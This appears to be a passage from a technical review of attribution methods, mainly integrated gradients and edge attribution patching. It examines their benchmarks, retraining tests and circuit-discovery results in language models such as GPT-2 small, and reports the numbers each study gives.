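A benchmark with known correct attributions could test the sizes of a method's attributions as well as their order, but someone has to define "correct". *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses three classification tasks with 20 features each, most of them pure noise. Its new method, also called AGOP-IxG, filters the gradient using patterns in the training data, then multiplies it by the input's difference from the average. The table gives the average rank correlation with the correct attributions.

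| Method | Linear | Few features, curved | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| IG | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

IG ranked below SHAP on all three tasks and assigned more of its attribution to noise features. However, for the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam defined the correct attribution as the true formula's gradient at the input, multiplied by the input. This definition favours methods that use the gradient at a single point, and IG and SHAP aren't designed to measure the quantity it describes. For example, one of the formulas contains $\sin(x_0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x_0$ goes from 0 to $\pi/2$. Its slope at $\pi/2$ is zero, so the benchmark counts zero as the correct attribution there, although $x_0$ caused the whole rise.

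Katakam also ran a retraining test on two real data sets. One, Adult Income, has 104 columns, including one-hot columns for categories. The score is the area under the accuracy curve as the test removes up to half of the columns, so lower is better. IG scored 0.3940, gradient × input 0.3942, LIME 0.3951, SHAP 0.3974 and AGOP-IxG 0.4005. These scores correspond to average accuracies between 78.8% and 80.1%, compared with 81.5% for the full model. On the second, about credit-card defaults, LIME came first and IG fourth, again with small differences.

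One-hot coding makes this test especially insensitive. The columns for a categorical feature add up to 1, so if the test overwrites one of them, the retrained network can recover the missing value from the others. Removing all of a feature's columns together would avoid this.

Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, treat attribution as a problem of choosing a small set of features. Each feature has a mask that is 1 if we keep it and 0 if we replace it with its baseline value, and IG runs on masks that can take any value in between. They prove that a feature's IG attribution differs from the effect of switching on that feature alone by at most

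$$\frac12\max\Bigl|\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}\Bigr|,$$

where $g$ is the output as a function of the masks $s$, and the maximum is over all features and all mask values between 0 and 1. So the two agree when features don't interact. The bound includes interactions at interior points, which no real on/off experiment can measure.

They also state that IG gives equal attributions to redundant features that affect the output only through their maximum. But IG is undefined for such features, as it is for ties under casting.

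Their own method runs IG, fixes the top features at their target values and repeats the process with the rest. On a data set of advertising clicks, they used each method to choose features and then trained new networks on those features. With ten features, the loss was 0.4641 for IG and as low as 0.4627 for their method. With thirty, the losses were 0.4533 and 0.4508. As in the other retraining tests, the differences were small.

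The method made more difference for the links in a graph, which are naturally binary. Axiotis and colleagues let each link's strength vary from 0 to 1, computed attributions and kept only the highest-ranked links. Their repeated method could remove more than half of the links with negligible loss of accuracy, and it compressed the graphs better than ordinary IG. Rerunning IG after fixing some links evidently gives a better set than ranking all of them at once.

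### Switching off connections inside a network

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models similarly use IG on masks to find a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough for a model to perform a task. A connection's mask is 1 if it carries its normal signal and 0 if it carries the signal from a corrupted prompt. For example, the normal prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key on the cabinet". Real experiments switch connections fully from one signal to the other, so they test only masks of 0 and 1.

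GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so switching each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the gradient on the normal prompt by the difference between the two signals. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that these estimates were about twice as large as the real effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error arises because the output curves as the signal changes, which a single gradient can't capture.

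Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which replaces the single gradient with the average of the gradients at five points between the corrupted and normal prompts. Unlike casting, EAP-IG changes the prompt's embeddings along the path, not the masks.

This path causes a problem for connections deeper in the network, whose signals change at uneven rates as the prompt changes. EAP-IG averages the gradient along the path, then multiplies it by the signal's total change. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) criticizes formulas of this kind for ignoring the uneven steps. For example, suppose a signal is $s=t^2$ and the output is $s^2$, where $t$ goes from 0 to 1 along the path. The signal and the output both rise by 1, but the gradient $2s$ averages 2/3, so the formula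 attributes only 2/3 to the signal. Conductance, an earlier extension of IG to internal signals, multiplies the gradient by the signal's change at each step and gets 1.

Hanna and colleagues compared the scores with the real effects of switching one connection at a time, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real effects on every task, always higher than the one-gradient method's. But the one-gradient method ranked the full set of connections more accurately, and EAP-IG's ranking was better only among roughly the top 50, which matter most for finding a circuit.

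They then kept the selected connections and corrupted all the others. EAP-IG's circuits preserved the model's performance at least as well as the one-gradient method's, and much better on two tasks. On matching a verb to its subject, the one-gradient circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. On naming categories, such as gems for diamonds, the best version of EAP-IG fully restored the model's performance with 2,000 connections, while the one-gradient circuit restored only half of it. On a task about who receives an object, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real switches quickly passed 80%.

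Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ran a larger comparison with four models and four tasks. They measured the gap between each circuit's performance and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is perfect. EAP-IG performed best on average over this measure and a second one that rewards only helpful connections. Its lead on the first measure was small, with an average score of 0.068 over the 11 combinations of model and task in the main table, compared with 0.075 for a single gradient and 0.72 for random circuits. Without one combination, where EAP-IG scored 0.02 and the single gradient 0.15, the single gradient would be slightly ahead.

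Actually switching one connection at a time wasn't always the best way to find a circuit either. For Qwen on the task about who receives an object, this method scored 0.49, far worse than EAP-IG's 0.02. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. They also note that measuring each connection separately can miss the effects of changing many together. If either of two connections is enough for the task, removing just one has no effect, so both look unimportant even though removing both makes the model fail. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also notes that accurate estimates of single effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

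Another method trains masks between 0 and 1 for all connections together, then rounds them. It did about as well as EAP-IG on two of the three combinations where it was practical to run, and worse on the third (0.20 against 0.08 for EAP-IG).

The choice of corrupted prompt matters here as much as the choice of baseline does for tabular data. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by looking for gradient patterns shared by different phrasings of a prompt. Its method matched or outperformed EAP-IG and related methods across twelve tasks in two small language models.

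The closest experiment to casting comes from *FlyHack* (2026), which studies simulations of the fly's visual system based on its real wiring. IG raises the strengths of all connections together from zero to their trained values. *FlyHack* compares the attributions with the effects of removing each connection individually, for 20 combinations of model and behaviour. Both IG and the one-gradient method ranked the important connections highly, whether the path started from zero, an average signal or a signal from another input. The sizes of the attributions were meaningful only for the kind of replacement the path represented.

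Even if IG handled mask values between 0 and 1 perfectly, it wouldn't measure the effect of removing one connection. With multilinear interpolation of the masks, IG would give each connection its Shapley value, which averages the connection's effect over all possible sets of other active connections. If either of two connections is enough for a behaviour, each has a Shapley value of half the total effect, but removing either one alone changes nothing.
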